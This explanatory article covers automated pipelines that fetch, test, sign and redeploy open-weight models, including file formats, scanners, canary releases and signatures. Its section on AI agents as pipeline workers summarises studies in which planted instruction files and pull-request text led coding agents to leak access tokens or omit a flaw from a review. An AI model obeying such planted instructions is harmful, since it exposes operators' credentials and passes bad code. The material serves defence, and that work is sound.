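# Automated pipelines for fetching, testing and redeploying open-weight models and their code

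## What an open-weight release contains and who looks after it once downloaded

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, the numbers that training produced, anyone can download and run. People often call such models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, prefer the narrower word, because most releases leave out the training data and the code that did the training. (The framework comes from Concordia AI, which works on AI safety and governance, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models itself.)

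The operator of a downloaded model is whoever runs it as a service or builds it into a product. A hosted chatbot's maker maintains it, but a downloaded model's operator has to notice new versions, fetch and test them, replace the old copy, and find out about flaws discovered later. An operator can hand much of this work to an update pipeline, which is software that detects when a new version is published, then tests and deploys it with little or no manual work. "Upstream" refers to the people who publish a model or its software, and "downstream" to the people who use, alter or serve it.

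### The hub

Operators usually get models from a hub, a public site for publishing and downloading them, and the best known is Hugging Face. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026), who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, reports that the hub has more than 3 million models, over 18 million users and 200,000 companies. These are the buyer's figures, and they differ from those in Hugging Face's documentation, which lists over 2 million models and 1.5 million datasets, three times Huang's number of datasets. The two counts presumably differ in date or method, so 3 million is best treated as a rough figure.

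Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026), dated December 4, reports that the purchase is still waiting on regulators. The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to a Reuters report summarised in Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promises that the platform will stay open to every model builder and will not require Nvidia hardware. A pipeline that fetches from the hub depends on the hub's accounts, access rules and uptime, whoever owns it.

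### The files in a repository

Each model on Hugging Face is stored in a repository, a folder with a version history kept in Git, the system most programmers use to track changes to source code. Every saved change, or commit, has its own identifier, which an operator can use to download the files exactly as they were at that point, unless the owner has since deleted them.

One example is Qwen2.5-7B, a model of roughly seven billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. PaddleNLP's *Qwen2.5-7B Files* lists fourteen files, and four of them account for nearly all of the total size.

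| Part | Size in Qwen2.5-7B | Can it run code on the operator's machine? | Can it change the model's answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 14.2 GB in four files | Not in this format; yes in pickle | Yes |
| Configuration (config.json) | 680 bytes | Only by pointing to Python files | Yes |
| Generation defaults (generation_config.json) | 138 bytes | No | Yes |
| Vocabulary and splitting rules | 10.9 MB in three files | No | Yes |
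| Tokenizer settings, usually with the chat template | 7.1 KB | The template is a program, normally confined | Yes |
| Python files | None here | Yes | Yes |
| README and licence | 14.8 KB | No | No |

The weights are large arrays of numbers, each with a name. The configuration gives the architecture family and the model's dimensions, such as the number of layers and their width. *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026), a guide to how these folders work, points out that the configuration does not fully define the computation, and that the array names are only conventions until some code interprets them. Running the model therefore requires separate code, usually from a library on the operator's machine. Most wrong values in the configuration make loading fail, which is harmless. A few, such as those that govern how the model tracks word positions, can change the model's answers without preventing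 it from loading.

A tokenizer turns text into numbers and back. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes one file for the learned vocabulary and others for special tokens, which mark things like the start of a text or the formatting of a chat. If somebody changes which number stands for which piece of text, the model receives a different prompt from the one the user typed, even though its weights haven't changed.

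The chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the single continuous text a language model reads, with markers showing who is speaking. *Ch 6 — Files & Versions*, an undated tutorial, places the template in the tokenizer settings, though newer repositories often put it in its own file. Because the template has conditions and loops and handles every message, an altered one could insert an instruction that neither the user nor the operator wrote. Loading software normally runs the template in a restricted interpreter with no access to files or the network. As long as that restriction holds, a bad template could affect the model's behaviour but not harm the machine.

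The optional Python files are a security risk to the machine that loads them. Publishers include them when a model's architecture is too new for the common libraries to support. Loading such a model runs the publisher's code with the same rights as the loading process, so libraries tend to require the user's permission first. *HuggingFaceRepo*, a reference page for Modular's loading software, lists the `trust_remote_code` setting as off by default. Operators have the most reason to switch it on when they want to use a new architecture in its first days, before anyone else has had much time to inspect the code.

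The README doubles as the model card. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* asks publishers to include technical specifications, test results and known limitations. The card cannot affect how the model runs, but it is the publisher's own description of the model, and an operator may have little other information when deciding what to test.

By default, Modular's software requests the revision "main", which is the current state of the repository. So does the file-fetching function in *repo utils* from vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. The vLLM function checks for a local copy first, but a new machine has none, so two servers that an operator sets up a week apart with the same command can end up running different files. Operators can prevent this by pinning, which means naming one exact version by its commit or by a hash, a short value computed from a file's contents that changes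 if any byte does.

### Pickle, safetensors and GGUF

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch, a leading framework for building models, long relied on it for weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. Opening the file runs those instructions, which can include importing a function and calling it. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) calls this a code-based format, as opposed to data-based formats, which only describe a model. PyTorch also has a weights-only mode that still reads pickle but accepts only arrays and simple values and blocks all imports during loading.

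Safetensors is data-based. Each file has a header listing every array's name, number type, shape and position, followed by raw numbers, and contains no instructions to execute. The file cannot rebuild a model by itself, so the library or the optional Python files have to supply the architecture. Some other data-based formats try to describe an entire model, and their security record is worse. Digregorio and colleagues examined tools that offered complete models and advertised secure loading, and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a crafted model run arbitrary code. Storing no code makes a format safer, but the program that reads the file can still have bugs.

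GGUF is a common format for running models on a personal computer or a single server. It packs the weights, settings, tokenizer and chat template into one file, so whoever makes the file chooses its chat template. The hub has a viewer that shows a GGUF file's settings before anyone downloads it.

### Quantized copies and other derivatives

Many GGUF files hold quantized weights. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, typically by rounding the weights in a small block to a small set of values and saving one scaling factor for the block. Qwen2.5-7B is published at two bytes per weight and takes up 14 GB. At about four bits per weight it would take up between 4 and 5 GB, small enough for a good laptop. Rounding changes nearly every number in the model and reduces accuracy somewhat, so the maker's test results are for a slightly different model from the one the operator runs.

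A quantized copy is one kind of derivative, a model made from another model. Others are made by further training on new data (fine-tuning) or by merging the weights of several models. The person who makes a derivative often has no connection with the original maker. Tse and colleagues worry that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training. They also worry that when a large share of applications are built on a few base models, a flaw in one model affects all the applications built on it at once.

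### The software around the model

A loading library, such as Hugging Face's Transformers, reads the configuration, picks the matching architecture code and loads the weights into it. An inference server, such as vLLM, takes requests over the network, groups them to keep the graphics processors busy, and returns the generated text. Operators commonly package the server, Python and every library, at fixed versions, in a container image. This is a packaged file system that lets the service run the same way on each machine.

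The library and the server depend on other packages, which have dependencies of their own. An operator who installs one inference server also installs dozens of packages, most of which the operator never chose and could not name. Each package has its own maintainers and releases, so the model is only one of a pipeline's many upstream sources, and usually not the one that changes most often.

### CI/CD

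The idea of automating all this comes from ordinary software, where it is called CI/CD, for continuous integration and continuous delivery. For example, a programmer at an online shop might correct the way the checkout rounds sales tax. When she submits the change, a server rebuilds all the shop's software and runs several hundred small tests, one of which fills a basket with three items and compares the total with the right answer. If a test fails, the change goes no further. A check that can block a version like this is called a gate. If all the tests pass, the server packages the new version and releases it to customers, either automatically or when someone presses a button.

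The same machinery also handles changes made by other people. A bot notices a new release of the payment library the shop relies on, edits the version number, and keeps the change if the tests pass. An update pipeline for models does the same with weights, but weights are harder to check. The tax fix changed a few lines that the programmer could read, and the basket had one correct total. A new set of weights is gigabytes of numbers that nobody can read line by line. The model's output may change for any prompt, and most prompts have no single right answer to compare it with.

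### Hosted models and downloaded copies

When a company keeps a model on its own servers, customers send text in and get text back. The company controls the copy they all use, so if it finds a flaw, it can change what runs on those servers, and every customer's next request goes to the corrected version. It can also watch for abuse, close an account, or withdraw the model altogether. However, Tse and colleagues concede that such a company still sees little of what customers eventually do with the output.

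Once a model is public, the maker can delete the repository but not the copies that others have made. Tse and colleagues describe release as one-directional, because a company can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. The maker also cannot see who is running the weights, so it cannot spot misuse, including copies whose new owners have trained the safeguards away, or contact the affected operators when something turns out to be wrong. It can publish a corrected version and a notice, but the correction helps only the operators who hear of it and choose to install it. Operators running a derivative must also wait for somebody to redo the fine-tuning or quantization on the corrected weights.

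In return, operators can keep their data on their own premises and inspect what they run. The model also stays the same unless they change it, so last month's test results still hold if nobody has touched the files or the software, but known flaws remain too. When a company rents out access to an open-weight model, its customers see a hosted model, but the company is the operator and has to do all of an operator's work. The original maker sees no more of how the model is used than it would with any other operator.

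### Four ways in

Harm can reach an operator through the model, through the software around it, or through the pipeline, and the model accounts for two of the four routes:

- **Code in the model files.** A pickle file or a bundled Python script runs when the library loads the model, and can do whatever the loading process has permission to do.
- **Behaviour in the weights or the chat template.** The machine stays perfectly healthy and the model gives bad answers, perhaps only when a chosen trigger appears in the prompt, in which case the planted behaviour is a backdoor. A scanner that looks for malicious code would find none in the weights.
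- **Flaws or malware in the surrounding software.** An honest mistake in an inference server may let a stranger's request take over the machine. Or an attacker gets into a package maintainer's account and publishes a poisoned release, which an eager pipeline then installs on its own.
- **The pipeline's own credentials.** To do its job a pipeline needs a token for the hub, a password for the store of container images, and the right to replace what is running in production. It also runs newly downloaded code in order to test it, before anyone knows whether that code is safe. If the code can read the credentials, an attacker can skip the gates and put a version of their own straight into service.

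## How an update pipeline works, step by step

An update pipeline is a chain of small jobs, and much of its security comes from keeping each job's permissions narrow. The job that downloads strangers' files from the hub doesn't need access to production, which a separate job can update without contacting the hub.

| Stage | In | Out | Permissions | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Message from the hub, or a scheduled query | Name of the changed repository | Receive messages, read the hub | The next scheduled query catches it |
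| Resolve | Branch or tag name | Full commit hash | Read the hub | Stop; the old pin stays |
| Download | Commit hash, list of wanted file types | Files in quarantine | Read the hub, write to quarantine | Retry, then delete partial files |
| Gates | Quarantined files | Test report | Read quarantine; no network, no credentials | Stop; keep the files for inspection |
| Convert and retest | Files that passed | Smaller copy, new hash, second report | Read quarantine, write to a build folder | Discard the copy |
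| Register | Tested copy and reports | Permanent registry entry | Add entries, never change them | Nothing to release |
| Canary | Registry entry | Measurements from real traffic | Read the registry, change traffic shares | New version's share returns to zero |
| Full release | Canary result | New version serves everyone | Change production | Roll back |
| Roll back | Last good release | Old version serves everyone | Change production without fresh approval | Alert a person |

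The stages below use an invented example with illustrative figures. An operator uses a 30-billion-parameter model to run a chatbot for a broadband company's customers. The published weights take up 60 GB at 16 bits each, and the operator serves a 4-bit copy of about 15 GB. The chatbot handles 200,000 requests a day. On Monday the model's maker publishes new weights. On Wednesday the developers of the inference server publish a patch for a security flaw.

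### Detecting a new version and fixing the commit

Hugging Face can notify a pipeline of changes through webhooks, which are messages sent to an address the operator has registered. According to Hugging Face's *Webhooks*, an operator can receive them for anyone's repository. A message about changed files includes the name of the branch or tag that changed and its old and new commits. The operator can set a secret for Hugging Face to include with each message, so the pipeline can discard forged ones.

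These events also fire when somebody opens a pull request, a proposed change that the owner hasn't accepted. A pipeline should therefore act only on changes to the main branch, or a stranger's proposal could trigger it. Hugging Face caps each webhook at 1,000 triggers per 24 hours, and messages can get lost while the operator's receiver is down. A sensible backup is polling, or checking the hub for the latest commit on a schedule, perhaps hourly.

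To update the software around the model, operators mostly use bots such as GitHub's Dependabot and Renovate, which propose each new version in a pull request. For dependencies without version numbers, Renovate's *Git Refs Datasource* follows the newest commit on a Git branch. This should work for weights too, since model repositories are Git repositories, but the operator has to write the matching rule by hand. A bot needs permission to propose changes but not to merge them.

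The pipeline then identifies the exact commit by the new hash in Monday's message. It doesn't ask for "main" again, because the branch may have moved in the meantime. Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* requires the full-length hash, not the seven-character short form. A tag such as "v1.0.0" is a poor substitute, since anyone who controls the publisher's account can point it at different files. *B615*, a rule in the Python security checker Bandit, flags downloads tied to a tag or branch as well as those with no version.

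### Downloading into quarantine

The US National Security Agency's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), written with other agencies from the US and four allied countries, tells organisations to inspect imported models in a separate, secure zone before running them in their main environment. The download job can write only to that zone, and its hub token needs only read access.

Hugging Face's download function accepts lists of file types to include or leave out. The operator in the example requests only safetensors and JSON files, so the function skips pickle files and Python scripts. If the new model needs a Python file, loading will fail at the next stage and a person will have to look at it, as the operator would want.

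Downloading 60 GB over a 1 Gbps connection takes eight minutes at full speed. If the connection drops, the job retries.

### The gates, and how an exit code stops a release

The pipeline runs the checks that take the least compute first. It compares hashes and any signatures, scans the files for malicious code, loads the model in a sandbox, and finally tests the model's answers.

A scanner can block a release through its exit code, the number every program returns when it finishes. GitHub's *Setting exit codes for actions* explains that zero means success and lets dependent tasks begin, while any other number marks a failure and makes GitHub skip the actions that follow. A nonzero code from the scanner is therefore enough to stop a release job that comes after the scan.

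Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration* documents a model scanner that returns 0 for no issues, 1 for issues (including warnings) and 2 if the scan fails. Promptfoo says 1 means someone should review the findings, but GitHub stops on either 1 or 2. An engineer tired of warnings holding up the work may add `|| true` to the command, which makes the line report success even if the scanner found issues or failed.

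One of Promptfoo's own sample jobs does this, then reads the scanner's written reports in a later step and fails if any contains a critical finding. This check can miss a failed scan. If a model comes in twelve files and the scan of one times out without leaving a report, the later step checks only the other eleven reports and could pass the model. The operator can prevent this by requiring one report per file or by leaving the exit code unchanged. Promptfoo also offers a strict mode for production, in which any finding blocks deployment.

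In the example the scanner returns 0 after twenty minutes. (How much a clean scan is worth is a matter for the experiments on scanners.) The pipeline then loads the weights and runs four tests:

- **Accuracy.** The model answers 2,000 questions from past conversations. The current version gets 91% right, and the new one may be at most two points worse.
- **Refusals.** It must turn down at least 98% of 300 requests that it should not fulfil.
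- **Format.** At least 99% of 200 replies meant for other software must parse correctly.
- **Speed.** It may be at most 10% slower.

The number of questions matters as much as the threshold. If one answer in ten changes between versions, chance alone would typically move the score on a 2,000-question test by about 0.7 points, so a two-point drop is probably real. With only 200 questions, chance would typically move the score by about 2.2 points and could easily cause a drop of that size.

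These tests need graphics processors, and many operators supply their own machines to run them. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* warns that jobs on such machines do not run in an isolated container, even when the operator has set up GitHub's other protections. The operator has to isolate the jobs, for example with a container that has no network access or credentials and that the pipeline destroys afterwards.

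### Converting, and testing again

The operator now quantizes the weights from 60 GB to about 15 GB. The converter rounds the weights and writes a new file with its own copy of the settings and perhaps the chat template. The server may also use different code for 4-bit arithmetic. The new file doesn't match the publisher's hash, so the pipeline computes a new one.

The NSA advises testing thoroughly after any modification and running a full evaluation before redeploying whenever the model version changes. Both recommendations clearly apply to quantization, though the NSA doesn't mention it in either.

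In the example, the 16-bit weights score 92.4%, above the minimum of 89%, but the 4-bit copy scores 84%. An engineer finds that an old version of the converter wrote the wrong value for a setting that controls word positions, but the model still loaded. With an updated converter, the copy scores 90.6% and passes. If the operator had tested only the downloaded 16-bit weights, customers would have got the 4-bit copy that scored 84%.

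Conversion may have a small security benefit. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies (2025, updated March 2026) list compression among the methods that can disrupt malware hidden in weights, though these methods often reduce performance. An operator shouldn't count on this benefit, since the agencies say only that such methods help against some attacks.

### The internal registry, and versioning weights with code

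An internal registry is the operator's own store of approved versions. Production servers fetch only from it, so they keep working if the hub is down or the publisher deletes the repository. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping a registry of the specific versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved. Commercial products already track versions by the hub's commits. In JFrog's *Hugging Face Repositories*, a model's revision ID corresponds to its Git commit hash, and in Buildkite's *Hugging Face*, which is still in preview, each commit becomes a separate package.

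The operator records the weights, tokenizer, chat template, converter, inference server and libraries together as one numbered release, because changing any of them could change the 90.6% score. The NSA likewise recommends keeping code, models, parameters, configurations and tests in a version control system with proper access controls.

NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_retriever.utils.hf_model_registry* ties weights to code by listing an exact revision for each model, and by default it raises an error for any model not on the list. New weights therefore require a code change, which goes through the same review as any other, and reverting the code also restores the weights that belonged to it. A lenient setting instead logs a warning and fetches whatever is on the main branch.

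In October 2025, the software company Red Hat published a pipeline that scans each model, packages it in a container that nobody can alter afterwards, records it in a registry and automatically deploys it to a test environment. It also opens a pull request for production, which a person has to approve. Red Hat's example trains its own small models, such as one that predicts which customers will leave, but the steps from scanning onwards would work equally well for a downloaded model. A short text file names the version that production should serve, and other software updates the servers to match. An operator could roll back by changing one line of that file to the old version.

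Wednesday's patch arrives while the new weights are in the registry but not yet in service. The operator first deploys the patched server with the old weights, which takes a few hours, and then uses it to rerun the tests on the new weights. Releasing both changes at once would be quicker, but if the answers got worse, nobody would know which change was responsible, and rolling both back would restore the security flaw. With separate releases, the pipeline can return to the old weights and keep the patch if the new weights give worse answers.

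GitHub can hold a production job until a person approves it. An operator can name up to six reviewers, and the job cannot read the production credentials until one of them approves. GitHub can also delay a job by up to 30 days, which is one way to make new packages wait before deployment. By default, administrators can bypass these rules, so an attacker with an administrator's account could too, unless the operator turns that setting off.

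### Canary release, full release and rollback

A canary release sends a small share of real traffic to the new version while the old one handles the rest. Google's *Canarying Releases* lists three requirements: a way to deploy the change to a subset, a way to judge whether the change is good, and a release process that acts on that judgement. The value of a canary release depends on how well it catches bad versions without raising false alarms about good ones.

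The operator in the example uses this schedule for new weights:

| Share of traffic | Duration | Requests to the new version | Problems it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 hour | About 80 | Crashes |
| 5% | 6 hours | 2,500 | Frequent errors, slowness, unhappy customers |
| 25% | 24 hours | 50,000 | Rarer errors |
| 100% | Until the next release | 200,000 a day | Everything else |

The old version fails on 0.3% of requests. During the first hour, the pipeline ends the canary after three failures, because a healthy version would reach three in about one canary run in 500. After that, it rolls back if the new version fails more than three times as often as the old one over the same period, if its slowest 5% of replies take over 20% longer, or if the share of customers who ask for a human is more than two percentage points higher.

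A longer canary gives better data but delays the release. A larger one is more representative but exposes more people to a bad version. Štěpán Davidovič, a Google engineer, described these trade-offs in a 2018 talk, according to New Relic, and added that extra metrics can make the result more accurate or just add noise. For the server patch, the operator accepts weaker evidence because every hour of delay leaves a known flaw open. The patched server gets 5% of traffic for an hour, 25% for another hour, and then all of it.

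The new weights begin their canary on Thursday. Nothing crashes in the first hour, but at 5% of traffic, 13% of customers ask for a human, compared with 10% on the old weights, so the pipeline rolls back. The new model handles follow-up questions badly, and the tests didn't reveal this because every test question was a single message. About 75 extra customers had to wait for a person, whereas a full release would have caused 6,000 such cases a day. The operator adds some of the failed conversations to the test set before trying again.

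Standard software metrics would have missed this. *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide for the open-source release tool Spinnaker, suggests watching latency, errors and saturation (how close a service is to its capacity), all of which would have looked fine while the answers got worse. Spinnaker combines its metrics into a score, with suggested starting thresholds of 95 for a pass and 75 for a marginal result, but no threshold helps if none of the metrics measures the content of the answers.

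Evidence on how much canary releases help is thin and comes from ordinary software. According to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*, the navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. Davidovich works at Waze and Chamley at Google Cloud, whose customers use the method, so the figure is best read as one satisfied user's estimate.

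Rolling back an update is simple. KServe's *Canary Rollout Strategy* explains that this open-source serving tool tracks the last version that received all the traffic and splits requests between it and the new one. To roll back, the operator sets the new version's share to zero. After a full release, though, KServe shuts down the old version's processes because they no longer receive traffic, so a later rollback has to load the old weights again. An operator who wants to roll back within seconds must pay to keep the old copy running for a while after the release.

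### Checking that two deployments behave alike

The example operator has servers at two sites that are supposed to run the same release. The obvious check is to compare the hashes of the weights, container image and settings across the sites. If any differ, the operator knows the releases differ without running any tests.

Identical model files can still produce different answers to the same prompt. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order differs between graphics processors, and it can change on a single processor depending on how many requests it handles at once. These small differences occasionally change which word the model ranks highest, and the replies diverge from that point. Comparing replies word for word would therefore produce false alarms.

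A steadier method gives both deployments the same fixed text and asks each how probable it finds every token, the word or part of a word that comes next. For N tokens, the average gap is

d = (1/N) × Σ |ln p_A − ln p_B|,

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities that deployments A and B assign to the same token. A value of 0.02 means that the probabilities typically differ by about 2%. The operator might accept anything below that and investigate above 0.1, after measuring what is normal for its own machines. A wrong chat template would not show up if the test text bypassed the template, so the operator also sends ordinary conversations through both sites and compares accuracy and refusals.

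The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends testing a model periodically to confirm that it behaves consistently and as expected, since a deviation could indicate poisoning or gradual drift. It also warns that comparing a model's behaviour with reference data is invalid if someone has tampered with that data. The operator should therefore keep the test texts and past results where the deployment jobs cannot change them.

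### AI agents as pipeline workers

Companies increasingly give parts of this work to AI agents, which are language models that can run commands and edit files. An agent might read an update bot's pull request, summarise what changed upstream, repair a test that the new version broke and recommend a merge. In September 2026, *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) found roughly 30,300 GitHub workflow files (which define automated jobs) that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, another 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 that refer to Google's.

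An agent in this position reads text from strangers while holding some of the pipeline's credentials. The risk is prompt injection, in which the text contains instructions that the agent follows. Isbarov and colleagues tested this by running real workflows. For each run, their software creates a temporary repository, plants the attack, triggers the workflow and checks what happened. They tried eleven attacks on five workflows built on tools from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, five times each. Each provider's tools were vulnerable to at least one high-severity attack.

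Only three of nine models followed any of the instructions when they were in a pull request's description. The attacks worked far better through files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, where a project's owners leave standing instructions for agents. The workflow copies the proposed change onto the machine before the agent starts, so a stranger can include such a file in the change, and the tool loads it as if the owners had written it. When the researchers used these files, both of the attacks they tried on each model succeeded against seven of the nine.

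In one attack, a pull request added a subtly flawed security module and an instruction file stating that a separate team reviewed such code. Claude's review mentioned the flaw only when the instruction file was absent. Other attacks got the agent to post an access token that the workflow had left on the machine.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both attacks through instruction files, so the choice of model matters, and all three large providers have since released stronger models. But the researchers point out that an attack that failed in all five runs could still have a success rate as high as 43%. The tool also still presents a stranger's file to the model as the owner's, however well the model resists.

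The researchers also repeated two of the attacks on Claude Code on GitLab and on Hugging Face's own pull-request agent. Attacks through instruction files worked every time on both. On Hugging Face, the token theft also worked through the plain description in all five attempts, although the same text had failed on GitHub and GitLab. This is the study's most worrying result for operators who manage their models on the hub. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent does not separate the owner's instructions from a visitor's text, but they did not confirm it.

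Testing on real workflows was necessary because simulators missed most of the attacks that worked. Isbarov and colleagues tried 69 possible attack routes in both the real workflows and three existing simulators. Fourteen routes worked in the real workflows. AgentDojo missed ten of these and the other two simulators missed all fourteen, largely because the simulated machines held no real access token to steal. None of the simulators was designed for pipelines, so the results are a reason for caution about using them to test pipelines rather than evidence that the simulators are faulty.

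*GitInject* confirms attacks in laboratory repositories, but it doesn't measure how many working projects are exposed. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines that question, starting with 1,033 AI-assisted actions, which are reusable components for GitHub workflows. Of these, 453 accept a prompt, 371 pass a model's output to later steps, and only 21 let the user control who can trigger them.

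They then wrote a program that traces whether text from an outsider can reach an agent's prompt, or pass through a model's answer into a later command. It analyzed 13,392 public workflows without running them and flagged 519. The researchers checked each flagged workflow by hand and judged 496 exploitable, about 3.7% of all those analyzed. Of the 496, 343 were previously unknown. Only 26 maintainers responded, and 24 of them accepted or fixed the problem.

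For most users, the situation is better than the figure of 21 in 1,033 suggests. The two most prominent actions with such controls, from Anthropic and OpenAI, account for about 73% of all uses of the ten most popular actions. The exploitable cases are concentrated elsewhere. GitHub's `ai-inference`, which has no such control, accounts for 393 of them, or about half of the 795 workflows that use it, compared with 13 of the 5,212 for Anthropic's main action. Copied templates may explain part of the difference, since seven of the 26 cases with a response have a file called `summary.yml`. Many of the possible effects are also modest, such as a wrong label on a bug report. Still, a control only helps if people leave it on, and OpenAI's own Codex repository had a workflow that allowed every GitHub user to trigger the agent.

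### Limiting what an agent can do

Isbarov and colleagues tested several defences against nine attacks delivered by pull request, and checked how many of five ordinary review tasks still worked.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks that still work (of 5) | Attacks that still succeed (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Do not leave the access token on the machine | 5 | 6 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 |
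| Remove .md files, including agent instructions | 4 | 3 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 4 | 0 |
| Let the agent comment but not merge | 4 | 9 |
| Token, tools and .md measures together | 4 | 2 |
| The same, plus trusted authors | 3 | 0 |

Keeping the token off the machine takes one line (`persist-credentials: false`), and there is little reason not to do it. Barring the agent from merging stops it from deploying a bad change by itself, but its review is still wrong. Limiting the agent to trusted authors stops all nine attacks because they all come from outsiders. Requiring human approval before each run works similarly but protects only when the person says no.

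An update bot complicates the trusted-author rule because the operator trusts the bot that opens the pull request, but the release notes and files inside come from upstream. A poisoned release could therefore deliver instructions under the bot's trusted name. Neither study tested this route, which matters most to an operator whose pipeline follows other people's software.

Wang and colleagues recommend checking that whoever triggers an agent has write access, giving each workflow only the permissions it needs, and checking the model's output against a fixed list of allowed values before any command uses it. They do not count a prompt such as "ignore injection attempts" as a defence, since the model reads it alongside the attack. They also suggest giving the agent only a bug report's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps the report's text out of the maintainer's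 instructions, but the agent still reads it.

For Wednesday's server patch, the example operator lets an agent read the changes with a read-only token and no access to the registry or production. The agent must answer "concern" or "no concern". A separate job receives only that answer and, if it is "concern", stops the release for a person to examine. Even if the answer is "no concern", the patch must still pass the scan, the tests and the canary, and a person must approve the release. An attacker who manipulates the agent can therefore make it overlook a flaw, but can't make the patch skip those checks.

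## What hashes, signatures and provenance records prove

The least demanding gate in the pipeline checks where the files came from and whether anyone has changed them. A hash is evidence that the files contain the expected bytes, a signature is evidence that a particular person or organisation approved them, and a provenance record is evidence that somebody produced them in a particular way.

The usual hash function, SHA-256, reduces a file of any size to 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same result. If the download's hash matches the expected one, the download is identical to the file that was originally hashed. But the operator has to get the expected hash from a trustworthy source. A hash copied from the same web page as the file proves little, because anyone who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too.

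A publisher makes a digital signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that somebody who controlled the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not that the signer examined them or that the right person controlled the key. An attacker who takes over the publisher's release pipeline can issue a malicious version with a valid signature.

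A provenance record is a signed statement of how a file came to exist, such as which source code and build machine produced it. It differs from a bill of materials, which lists what a system contains. The best-known framework for provenance records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). As McCann explains in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), SLSA's records cover the build environment and the source repository but not the file's route from the build to the user.

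Hashes, signatures and provenance records show the operator that nobody altered the model after its maker signed it, and that other people's findings about files with the same hash apply to this copy too. They don't show that the model is safe. A company could unknowingly train a model on data poisoned to plant a backdoor, sign the result and publish an accurate record of the training, and the model would still pass every check.

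### Signing a model directory

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signing models in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe one signature that covers a whole set of files, whatever their format or size. The process has five steps:

1. The signing program computes a hash for every file in the model's folder, including the configuration, tokenizer and chat template.
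2. It writes the file paths and hashes into a list, called the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the manifest and signature together in a separate file, normally `model.sig`, which the publisher can store beside the model.
4. If the publisher uses Sigstore, a public signing service, Sigstore also records the signature in a public log called Rekor, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to remove old ones.
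5. Before loading the model, the operator's software checks the signature. It then hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest, which is the order that *model-signing 1.1.1*, the project's own software, follows.

With Sigstore, publishers don't have to guard a private key for years. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as one on GitHub, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties a temporary key to that account. Anyone can search Sigstore's public log of signatures, so a company can look for ones that somebody else made in its name. Publishers who don't want to depend on Sigstore can use their own certificates or plain keys.

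The manifest also records which files belong together. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if a publisher signs each file separately, somebody can combine signed files that were never meant to be used together. They could, for example, pair the newest weights with last year's tokenizer. Each file would pass its own check, but the model would receive scrambled text.

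### One changed file

Suppose the maker of the broadband chatbot's model signs Monday's release. An attacker then gains write access to the maker's repository on the hub, but not to the account that the maker uses for signing. The attacker adds a sentence to the chat template that tells the model to ask customers for their card numbers. The operator's software finds the following (the hashes are invented and shortened):

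| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | 4be1… | 4be1… |
| tokenizer_config.json | 90c7… | e3a2… |
| model-00001.safetensors | 7d58… | 7d58… |

The signature is still valid because the attacker hasn't touched the manifest. But the second row doesn't match, so the check fails and the pipeline stops. In a cruder demonstration, Red Hat signs an IBM model and then deletes its configuration file, and the software reports a signature mismatch.

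The attacker could also write e3a2… into the manifest. All the hashes would then match, but the maker's signature would no longer match the manifest. If the attacker signs the new manifest with another account, the hashes and signature pass, and only the signer's identity is wrong. The operator therefore has to state in advance whose signature to accept. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* includes the expected identity for this reason, and IBM's *Signature verification* gives users of its Granite models the email address to enter.

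Some attacks depend on how strictly the operator applies the check. If an attacker alters the model and deletes `model.sig`, a pipeline that treats a missing signature as a warning will still load the altered model. Sigstore's *Releases* describes an option to ignore files that are in the folder but not in the manifest. This lets an operator keep notes beside the model, but it would also let through a Python script that an attacker added.

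An old release with its original signature passes every check described so far. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, warns that an attacker who controls the storage could substitute an earlier signed version with a known flaw, or a different model from the same publisher. To prevent this, the operator can check the model's name and version as well as the signer, or pin the exact hash. Pinning blocks both substitutions, but it can't verify a version the operator has never seen. It is therefore sensible to use the signature to check that a new version is genuine, then pin its hash until the next update.

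### Signing only the weights

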